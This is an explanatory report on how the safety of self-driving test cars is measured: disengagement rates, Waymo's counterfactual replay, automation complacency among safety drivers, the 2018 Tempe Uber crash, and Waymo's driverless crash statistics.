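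In the last reporting year, which ended in November 2025, the test cars covered more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That total excludes simulation, private roads, other states and cars running under commercial deployment permits. When a company moved its most mature cars into commercial service, its reports therefore covered only the less mature cars still in testing.

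The California DMV warned that disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies, but people used them to judge safety anyway. When the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog attacked Uber's robotaxi plans as a "reckless experiment", it pointed out that Nuro, the software company behind the Lucid robotaxis, averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Nuro's software may have become worse, but the company may also have chosen harder streets, started testing new features or told its drivers to take over sooner. The two averages are consistent with any of these explanations.

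### Why the rate is a poor measure of safety

A disengagement count can give a takeover because of a jerky ride the same weight as a swerve to avoid a cyclist. A company's definition of disengagement determines how many of the trivial cases it counts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles. That same year, Waymo's operators in Phoenix ended automated driving at least 4,400 times per million miles, a rate derived from results in Schwall and colleagues' paper. The locations differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition. That paper counts every end of automated driving, while California's rule covered only technology failures and takeovers required for safety.

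California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The text of the rule was narrower. Since even the regulator's description didn't match the text, companies could easily have read the rule differently from one another.

Disengagement rates also depend on the route. Suppose two companies use identical software that needs one takeover per 10,000 miles on motorways and ten per 10,000 miles in cities. A company that does 90% of its driving on motorways will report 1.9 disengagements per 10,000 miles, and one that does 90% in cities will report 9.1. California's reports gave the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so outsiders couldn't correct for this. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) concludes that without data on place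 and time, such reports often can't show how safe a system is compared with other systems or human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise says that the rate reflects both the system and the test conditions.

The disengagement rate also changes with the driver's trust. Suppose a fleet makes 20 hazardous errors in a year. Its wary drivers catch 19 of them and take over another 80 times when the car was driving safely, so the company reports 99 disengagements and has one crash. The next year the software makes 20 errors again, but the drivers trust it more, so they catch only 16 and take over needlessly 20 times. The company now reports 36 disengagements, a fall of 64%, while crashes have risen from one to four.

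Researchers have tried to measure trust by separating driver-initiated takeovers from software-initiated ones. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which automatic disengagements fell while the rate of manual ones stayed high, and takes this as a sign that people still don't trust the cars. Another explanation is that the software had stopped detecting its own failures, leaving the drivers to catch them. Estimates of the share of disengagements that drivers initiate also vary. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, review one study in which drivers initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements and another, across companies, in which they initiated 25%.

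Song and colleagues also analysed 168 California crashes in which the car had been driving itself. A disengagement occurred in 24% of them, and the collision was the next event after 68% of those disengagements. The sample contains only crashes, so these figures don't show how often disengagements lead to one. Two earlier studies in their review started from all reported disengagements and found that 0.5% and 0.8% led to a crash.

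More detailed records make disengagements more useful as evidence. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes a tool at the chipmaker Nvidia that blocks automated driving after each disengagement until someone fills in a survey on the reasons, the car's position and how uncomfortable the manoeuvre was. The survey captures details while people still remember them, but having to complete it after every takeover could discourage drivers from taking over in doubtful cases.

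California has dropped the count because, according to its DMV, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Manufacturers now report takeovers only when the driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes many trivial events, but it could also exclude serious ones in which the software worked as designed and made a bad decision. The replacement measures that the DMV proposed in February 2026 also include hard braking on faster roads, in tests with and without a driver. The definition of hard braking is the same at both supervision tiers, which makes the tiers easier to compare, although a nervous safety driver can also brake hard.

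### Trends help with planning

Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so a company can see a trend in them much sooner. Zhao and colleagues fitted software reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the timing of past failures, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They improved the forecasts by correcting for earlier forecasting errors. A company could use such a forecast to estimate how many engineers it will need to review next quarter's disengagements.

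However, Zhao and colleagues argue against using the forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. A company can lower its disengagement rate by discouraging takeovers, and drivers may overlook hazards that happen to end harmlessly. Better software can also make drivers worse at stepping in, because they pay less attention or doubt that the car needs them.

Even if the company counted hazardous errors perfectly, a trend across updates would be weak evidence for a safety decision, because the decision concerns the latest version and the trend contains no data about it. Suppose five updates in a row each halve the rate of hazardous errors, from 32 per million miles to one. The trend predicts a rate of 0.5 after the sixth update. If that update contains a bad fault and the true rate is ten, the forecast stays at 0.5 until new failures occur, and the fleet will drive 100,000 miles on average before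 the first.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a safety argument could use trends to supply the prior confidence for their conservative Bayesian method. The company would first have to remove needless takeovers from the data, add the hazards its drivers missed, and show that events forecast with 99% confidence happen about 99% of the time, which people have rarely checked for these models.

### Waymo's replay, step by step

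Waymo tried to find out what each takeover had prevented. Its counterfactual replay, as Schwall and colleagues describe it, has these steps:

1. Engineers give the simulator the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. The simulator then runs the driving software forward for a few seconds. It uses the version that was in the car that day, because Waymo had already improved later versions using these same takeovers.
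2. The simulator checks whether the car's new path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If there is no overlap, the replay counts no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, the simulator replaces the other person's recorded movement with a modelled reaction. Waymo had fitted its models to data on real collisions and near-collisions, with limits on how quickly people respond and how hard they can brake or swerve.
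4. If the two still touch, engineers grade the contact from S0, in which they expect no injury, to S3, in which critical injuries are possible. The grade depends on what the car hits, at what speed and at what angle.

The third step prevents false alarms. In the paper's example, the car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator, seeing that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over to keep the car moving. In the replay, without the takeover, the car slows down, but the recorded driver behind it doesn't, because the real car kept moving. Without a modelled reaction, the simulation would show a rear-end crash that an alert driver would have avoided.

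### What the replay added

In 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 without, Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts and 27 simulated ones. Two of the real contacts happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it. Schwall and colleagues list these two under their simulated outcomes, so their published totals are 18 real and 29 simulated contacts. In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the replay showed no contact.

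One of the 18 real contacts happened in a driverless car, so it doesn't belong in the supervised rate. The other 17 amount to 2.8 contacts per million miles with an operator. Adding the 29 simulated contacts gives 46, or 7.5 per million miles. The 2.8 is slightly too low for the raw record because it excludes the two reclassified contacts, which did happen. Including them gives 3.1, so the replay raises the rate by a factor of about 2.4.

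It also changes which types of crash look common:

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | Schwall and colleagues |
| Angled, mostly crossing or turning traffic | 1 | 14 | Schwall and colleagues |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 | Schwall and colleagues |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the stopped car | 1 | 2 | Schwall and colleagues |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | Schwall and colleagues |
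| Head-on | 0 | 1 | Schwall and colleagues |

Almost all the angled collisions appear only in the replay, because an operator can often avoid a car that pulls out of a side street. An operator can do little about being hit from behind while waiting at a red light, so the real contacts alone make other drivers running into the back of Waymo's cars look like the main problem. The angled collisions tend to be more serious. Of the seven contacts with an operator present that set off an airbag, or would have, five were simulated.

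Schwall and colleagues stress that nearly every contact involved an error by another road user, such as running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. That helps determine fault, but it doesn't show that the software drove as well as anyone could have. In 27 of these situations, the operator took over and there was no contact. The operators were carefully selected, trained drivers whose only task was to watch, so an ordinary driver might not have avoided contact.

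No contact, real or simulated, reached grade S2 or S3. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such crashes is about 0.5 per million miles, if the replay is right. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes, and that Waymo relies on other tests for those.

### How far to trust a replay

The simulator gives each road user one fixed reaction, although real people vary. A typical driver might brake in time when a distracted one would not. The replay can therefore produce false contacts or miss real ones, but many more could be missed than false. At most 29 simulated contacts could be false alarms. More than 27,000 disengagements ended without a simulated contact, and if one in 1,000 of those would really have led to a contact, the replay missed at least 27. The total would then rise from 46 to at least 73, or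 about 12 per million miles. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so the real share may be much smaller. Schwall and colleagues suggest giving each replay a probability of contact instead of a yes or no, which would solve part of this problem.

Some results depend on a judgement about one person. In the head-on case, a driver came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. The assumption is plausible, but an alert driver might have avoided the crash.

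The replay is so short that it can show whether the car would have hit the van in front, but not where the car would have been ten minutes later if nobody had corrected a wrong turn. It also leaves out second collisions after the first impact, though in police data for similar roads these are rarely worse than the first. Extending the simulation to ten minutes wouldn't solve the problem, because the longer it runs, the more of it is invented behaviour by other people.

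Waymo built the simulator, and its models of human behaviour are proprietary. An outside assessor can read the descriptions of the 47 contacts but can't rerun the thousands of cases in which the simulator found no contact. A developer could make such results easier to trust by running the simulator from random moments when nobody took over and publishing how often it predicted what happened. An assessor could also ask to review a random sample of the takeovers that the replay marked as harmless, since most of the missed contacts would be there.

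### What the log has to record

Salako and Muhammad explain how to label each decision of a safety monitor, software that checks a car's planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. Engineers decide in advance what counts as a correct decision. They can judge a decision by what happens next if the monitor allows the movement and nobody else steps in, but they need a replay if the monitor intervenes.

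In the paper's invented log, the monitor intervenes with an object 22.4 metres ahead when it should have let the car continue (a false alarm). Two decisions later, with the object 20.9 metres ahead, it lets the car continue when it should have intervened (a miss). A coarse log would record both simply as failures.

To measure how much this detail matters, Salako and Muhammad imagine an assessor who is 90% sure that the monitor meets a very strict target. The assessor wants 95% confidence in a limit on its failure rate and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else. If the monitor never fails, the detail makes no difference. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor using the coarse log calculates that roughly 10 billion more correct decisions will restore the 95% confidence, while the detailed log raises that number to about 10 trillion. If the assessor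 can't rule out that a good monitor might never make one of the two kinds of error, no number of further correct decisions will restore that confidence.

A cautious assessor has to allow for every belief that fits the evidence, including the belief that a good monitor raises false alarms but never misses a hazard. Under that belief, a single recorded miss proves that the monitor is bad. If the log records only "a failure", the failure might have been a false alarm, so the assessor stays more confident in the monitor than the full facts would justify.

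An assessor who has only a coarse log can still get a conservative answer by repeating the calculation for every possible mix of errors and using the lowest result. With two failures, the possible mixes are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor might never make one kind of error, the result is zero confidence, and a detailed log would give the same answer. Otherwise, the lowest result may be below what the real mix of errors would support, because the developer left one field out of the log.

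The huge numbers are illustrative. They describe decisions by one component and don't translate into crashes per mile. The calculations also assume that engineers label every decision correctly, which is doubtful when the labels come from replays. The same two labels are still useful for a human supervisor, who can also intervene needlessly or miss a hazard. A disengagement report lists only takeovers, so it omits any hazard that the driver missed and that ended harmlessly.

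### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new system receives live data and proposes actions, but a person or an older system stays in control. For example, a company can send a new web service copies of real requests and discard its answers. A carmaker can run new software in cars that people drive themselves and compare its proposals with what the drivers do. Shadow mode can expose the system to a very large number of real situations, and its proposals can't hurt anyone.

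Salako and Muhammad's labelling rule helps show where this works well. If a proposal can't affect what happens next, engineers can often tell from later events whether it was right. Suppose an emergency braking system in shadow mode proposes a full stop, and the driver carries on down an empty road. They don't need a simulator to know that the proposal was a false alarm. They can also use later events to check the software's predictions of where other cars will go.

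Shadow mode provides much weaker evidence about decisions that lead to further decisions. Suppose the software proposes overtaking a lorry, but the driver stays behind it. A second later, the software receives images from behind the lorry and proposes overtaking again. After ten seconds, the log contains ten disagreements that are one decision repeated, and nothing about how the software would have handled the other lane. The developer would need a simulation to find that out. It would have the same problems as Waymo's replay, and unlike in Waymo's case, the software would not have been driving at any point.

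High agreement can be misleading too. On a straight, empty road almost any software will agree with the driver, so a 99.9% agreement rate may mostly reflect easy driving. The driver can also be wrong, in which case making the same mistake counts in the software's favour.

Every situation in a shadow record is one that a human driver got into. The record therefore measures the error rate that Ross and Bagnell's theorem starts from. Under that theorem, total errors can grow with the square of the task's length once the software acts for itself. Other road users are responding to the human's driving, so the record can't show how they would react to the software's. Supervised driving lets the software's choices take effect until someone stops it. A developer who skips supervised driving because the shadow results look good won't see how the software copes with the consequences of its own decisions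 until nobody is there to take over.

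## Measuring the supervisor: automation complacency

Counts and replays of takeovers include only cases where the supervisor acted. An assessor also needs the catch rate, the share of hazardous errors that the supervisor stops in time, and this rate isn't fixed even for a well-trained person. People tend to watch a machine less closely the better it works, which psychologists call automation complacency, so a catch rate measured in the first month of a test may be far too high by the twelfth.

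### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic statement of the problem, deals mainly with industrial process plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they regard human operators as unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

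Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both taking over a process and monitoring it. Manual skill fades without practice, so a former expert who takes over may make the process swing back and forth around its target, as a beginner would. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. People who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but nobody can do this before an emergency. Bainbridge also concludes from Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

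The obvious remedies have similar weaknesses. A company can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It can add an alarm, but someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover. Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the discipline's own remedies, such as training and procedures, can also add to the problem they are meant to solve.

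A safety driver has one advantage over the plant operator because a test car in early development makes enough mistakes to keep the driver busy. Bainbridge's argument implies that this advantage disappears as the software improves.

### What the experiments found

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simplified flight simulator and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. The system handled either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes, and this number stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

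Even the better of the two constant systems missed one fault in eight, so a machine doesn't have to be nearly perfect for people to stop checking it.

When watching the gauges was their only task, the volunteers detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This is a good argument for giving a supervisor no other tasks. But they saw several failures per session, while the supervisor of a mature system may wait weeks for one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to that situation by including only one failure in a 30-minute session. Among people who also had other tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

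Drivers who are watching the road can also fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) put 106 drivers in highly reliable automated cars on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their responsibilities, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. They apparently saw it and expected the car to avoid it.

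Those 76 drivers therefore had a catch rate of at most 72%, and allowing for chance, the figure could be from about 61% to 81%. This rate applies to a first surprise after half an hour of perfect driving. Professional safety drivers, who have seen their cars fail, may well do better.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, mostly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

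*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) used cameras to measure attention on real streets. Seven people acted as safety drivers over 25 laps in Sydney, and the study compared the direction of each person's head with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. It rated attention as low in ten of the laps and reports that attention declined as people got used to the technology. The method sorts laps into a higher and a lower group and would do so even if everyone had been alert, so the ten laps don't show that 40% of supervision was inadequate. The decline over time is more informative, but it comes from only seven people.

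### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip from the car's data and in-cab video, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

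The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. The driver spent 34% of the moving time looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times. Her final look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid violent braking at false alarms, Uber's engineers had designed the software to hold back braking for one second after recognising an emergency and to rely on the driver in the meantime. The driver got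 no warning when that second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the engineers hadn't allowed it to brake hard to soften a crash that it could no longer prevent.

No supervisor could have reacted to that alert in time. In Song and colleagues' review of California's test data, drivers took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to take over after a warning, and researchers expect that time to grow as drivers come to trust the cars. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash. So only someone already watching the road could have caught this error.

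Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The supervised record contained little sign of the danger. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles at 11.2 miles a lap. The driver had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber had logged in that mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Presumably the software handled some of these encounters and the drivers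 handled others, so the weakness would not have appeared in the crash list.

Uber had also weakened the supervision. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, the company gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the driver and removed a layer of protection.

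A camera filmed the driver, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so the total number of checks is unknown. This driver had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos.

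The driver broke a clear rule, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. But it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for failing to plan for it. Someone judging the 50,000 trips would have needed to know how attentive the drivers were. Uber could have used its videos to find out but hadn't.

### A safer system can have a worse record

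Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its supervisor as one combined system. Leaving aside any harm that the supervisor causes, its harm rate is:

> supervised harm rate = hazardous error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a test fleet's software makes 100 hazardous errors per million miles. The drivers face one every 10,000 miles, so they stay alert and catch 99% of them, which leaves one harmful crash per million miles. A year later, the software makes ten such errors per million miles, but the drivers have relaxed and catch 80%, which leaves two crashes. The crash rate has doubled even though the software makes a tenth as many errors, so a manager who looked only at crashes might withdraw the better software.

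Koopman and Osyk conclude that supervising a car can become harder as its software matures. The supervised harm rate rises whenever the share of errors the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. In the example, errors fell by a factor of ten, while the missed share rose by a factor of 20, from 1% to 20%. The missed share can't exceed 100%, so the harm rate must eventually fall if errors keep getting rarer. Once the software makes only one hazardous error per million miles, even a driver who misses every error lets through only one in that distance. The risk to other road users may therefore peak at an intermediate stage, when the car is reliable enough that its driver stops watching but not yet good enough to drive alone.

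The peak is plausible but not inevitable. If the drivers in the example had still caught 95% of errors in the second year, harms would have halved. The laboratory studies can't show where a peak would lie, because their machines failed every few minutes or once in half an hour, while a mature car may go for months between hazardous errors.

An assessor who knows the catch rate can work backwards to the error rate from either the harms or the takeovers that prevented harm, but a wrong catch rate can distort the estimate from harms much more. In the second year, the log has two harms and eight such takeovers, and the drivers catch 80% of errors. Dividing the harms by the missed share gives 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 errors, and dividing the takeovers by the caught share gives 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. If the assessor wrongly believes that the drivers still catch 99%, the estimate from harms rises to 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200,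 while the estimate from takeovers falls only to 8 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 8.1. But to use the takeovers, someone first has to separate the eight that prevented harm from the needless ones, for example with a counterfactual replay.

The same log gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The drivers stopped eight errors out of ten, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Measuring a rate of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 hazardous errors. At ten errors per million miles, that means 25 million miles and about 50 harmful crashes, so a developer needs a way to test the supervisors that doesn't depend on real failures.

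### Measuring the catch rate

Developers can test a supervisor with seeded faults, which are errors they introduce on purpose to see whether the supervisor reacts. On a test track, engineers can stage an obstacle, as Victor and colleagues did. On a quiet road, they could make the car drift slowly towards the edge of its lane and have the software correct it after two seconds if the driver hasn't. The rule of three also applies here. If a group of drivers catches 59 seeded faults in a row, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the group catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 in a row.

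The most obvious objection is that staged faults are easier to spot than real ones. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a large difference of this kind in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12%. The difference came from the circumstances, probably mainly from how often the radiologists expected to find cancer. A developer who tests safety drivers in an afternoon full of staged emergencies is likewise likely to underestimate how many faults they would miss in normal driving.

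Spacing the faults out helps, but seeded faults still differ from real ones because engineers can seed only faults that they have thought of and can stage safely. In Tempe, the car made its error while driving steadily down its lane, with nothing unusual in its behavior to attract the driver's attention. Seeded faults such as sudden swerves and late braking would have tested a different skill. Developers can copy faults from real takeovers and near misses, but those are mostly faults that somebody noticed. It is therefore safer to treat a seeded catch rate as an upper estimate of the real one.

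Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If a car makes a real hazardous error every 100,000 miles and engineers seed one every 1,000, the driver meets 100 seeded errors for each real one and has a reason to stay alert. This is useful, but the measured catch rate then applies to a driver who expects an error every 1,000 miles. The rate may fall if seeding stops, so the company should keep seeding errors at the same frequency for as long as it relies on the figure.

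Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a system's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting the system. She cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Distrust is less of a problem in a safety driver, whose job is to doubt the car, but a distrustful driver also takes over needlessly. A driver who brakes at the slightest doubt would have an excellent catch rate, so a developer should report needless takeovers alongside that rate. The developer should also label seeded faults separately in the log, or an assessor will count them against the software.

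Developers can also audit for errors that the supervisor missed. Someone who wasn't in the car reviews a random sample of the driving, including stretches with no takeover, and looks for moments when the driver should have acted. The audit finds close calls that ended harmlessly, perhaps because a cyclist swerved. Close calls are far more common than crashes and test the same attention from the driver, though they aren't hazardous errors in the strict sense.

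If the reviewers don't know when the driver took over, the catch rate can be estimated from the overlap between the dangerous moments they find and the driver's takeovers. If the reviewers find 50 dangerous moments and the driver acted in 40 of them, the estimated catch rate is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. If the driver acted in 80 dangerous moments in total, there were probably about 100, including some that neither the driver nor the reviewers noticed. The calculation assumes that the driver and the reviewers miss moments independently. In practice, both will tend to miss the subtle ones, which makes the catch rate look better than it is. It is also difficult to hide the takeovers from the reviewers, because the car's behaviour changes when a person starts driving. The reviewers may have to judge only the seconds before each takeover.

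### Raising the catch rate

After the crash, Uber's self-driving unit went back to two people per car, shortened the time at the wheel and installed a camera that detects when the driver looks away from the road. According to the NTSB, these changes begin to address the failures of oversight. The agency didn't measure their effect, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

The new camera system sounds a chime and sends a supervisor a report when the driver has looked away for several seconds. If "several" means three, a chime on the night of the crash would have sounded about three seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the driver needed to brake hard about two seconds before impact, so she would have had roughly one second to look up, understand and brake. The earlier warnings would probably have mattered more. Seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three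 seconds, and about a quarter of an hour into the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. A company that received those reports live could have told her to stop the car.

Gaze monitoring works well against phone distraction but much less well against misplaced trust in the automation. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, the drivers who crashed were looking straight at the obstacle, so a gaze camera would have rated them attentive. Drivers may also come to rely on the monitoring system itself. In the design of a driving simulator study with 91 participants, de Winter and co-authors suggest that one way to reduce this reliance is to give a distracted driver automated backup without announcing whether it is active.

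A second observer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. If they are chatting, or each relies on the other, they may still catch only 80%. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had failed to report. Training people about this kind of error didn't reduce such misses either, although it made them less likely to follow wrong advice from the automation. In Tempe, however, a second person's presence could have made a large difference, since few people would watch television at the wheel next to a colleague.

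Shorter shifts have weaker support than one might expect. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after 4.5 hours. It cut this to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. That should reduce fatigue, but the NTSB had found no sign that the driver, who had been on duty in the car for about 45 minutes, was tired. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, and Bainbridge's limit for watching an uneventful display is half an hour, so two hours without a break is still long.

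Giving supervisors some of the work back may help more than a rest. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this by having people temporarily do the automated task by hand before they returned to monitoring it. Their monitoring improved whether the switch came at a planned time or only after their performance had dropped. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift to preserve their skill. A robotaxi company could have its safety drivers drive manually for ten minutes of every hour. It would collect about 17% fewer automated miles, but its drivers would be more likely to pay attention during the remaining ones.

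## What happened when safety drivers were removed

A company has to remove its safety drivers to see how its cars drive alone. Waymo, Tesla and Cruise (General Motors' former self-driving unit) have all done this on public roads. Their records are the best available check on estimates from supervised driving, although the companies usually changed other things when they removed the drivers.

### California's permit ladder

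The California DMV requires a manufacturer to complete at least 50,000 test miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, before moving from supervised to driverless testing, and again before moving from driverless testing to commercial service. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, adds that low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per phase and that no other state will set a fixed mileage.

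By the rule of three, 50,000 crash-free miles rule out only crash rates above 60 per million miles, or about one per 17,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would crash about every 17 months. For heavy vehicles, the bound is one crash per 167,000 miles. The requirement also sets no limit on crashes, only a distance, so a fleet could have several crashes and still meet it.

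The application must comprehensively describe the manufacturer's safety case, covering hardware, software and operations, and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it. A firefighter can ask a safety driver to move a test car that is in the way. Without a safety driver, the manufacturer also needs a plan for emergency crews, with instructions for moving the car out of traffic and checking for passengers, and it must answer their calls within 30 seconds.

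The DMV can later limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives in. It can therefore reverse part of a promotion without shutting down the service.

### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo enters a new area in steps. People drive the cars first, then the software drives with a trained operator on board, and finally it drives alone. Waymo (2020) describes how the company examines the hardware, the driving behaviour and the running of the fleet before approving each step. For driving behaviour, it checks whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips without a driver and obeys traffic rules. Much of the evidence comes from tests of specific scenarios and from simulations, including counterfactual replays.

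Each approval covers one configuration of the system in one set of conditions. Waymo examines the car most closely before removing the operator, because the operator is one of the things reducing the risk. Waymo approves a deployment after judging that it creates no unreasonable risk, and outsiders can't recalculate that judgement.

In 2025 Waymo published a newer list of twelve criteria for approving a software release. They include predicted collision risk, whether the car obstructs traffic, and whether it follows the rules of the road. On its current safety page, Waymo treats its crash statistics as a check after the fact and says it judges readiness through its safety case.

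Waymo removed its operators gradually. In early 2020 it gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which 5–10% (50 to 200) had no driver. By that September its cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those without an operator. The pattern was similar in San Francisco, where driverless mileage grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Waymo's first-year driverless mileage in each place was thus not much above California's new minimum, and at that point the company had to rely mostly on other evidence.

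### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo now has a great deal of direct evidence. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
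| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Even with so few events, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate. The cars had no safety drivers, so this bound doesn't depend on assumptions about their effect.

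Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury rate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the reporting adjustment, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison excludes freeways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that it is also biased because robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash exposes fewer people to injury.

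Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared self-driving cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, whereas human drivers don't call the police about a scraped bumper. So the researchers read each incident description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 incidents involving self-driving cars, 22% met that standard or might have met it.

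On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and count different crashes, but anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which crashes it counts.

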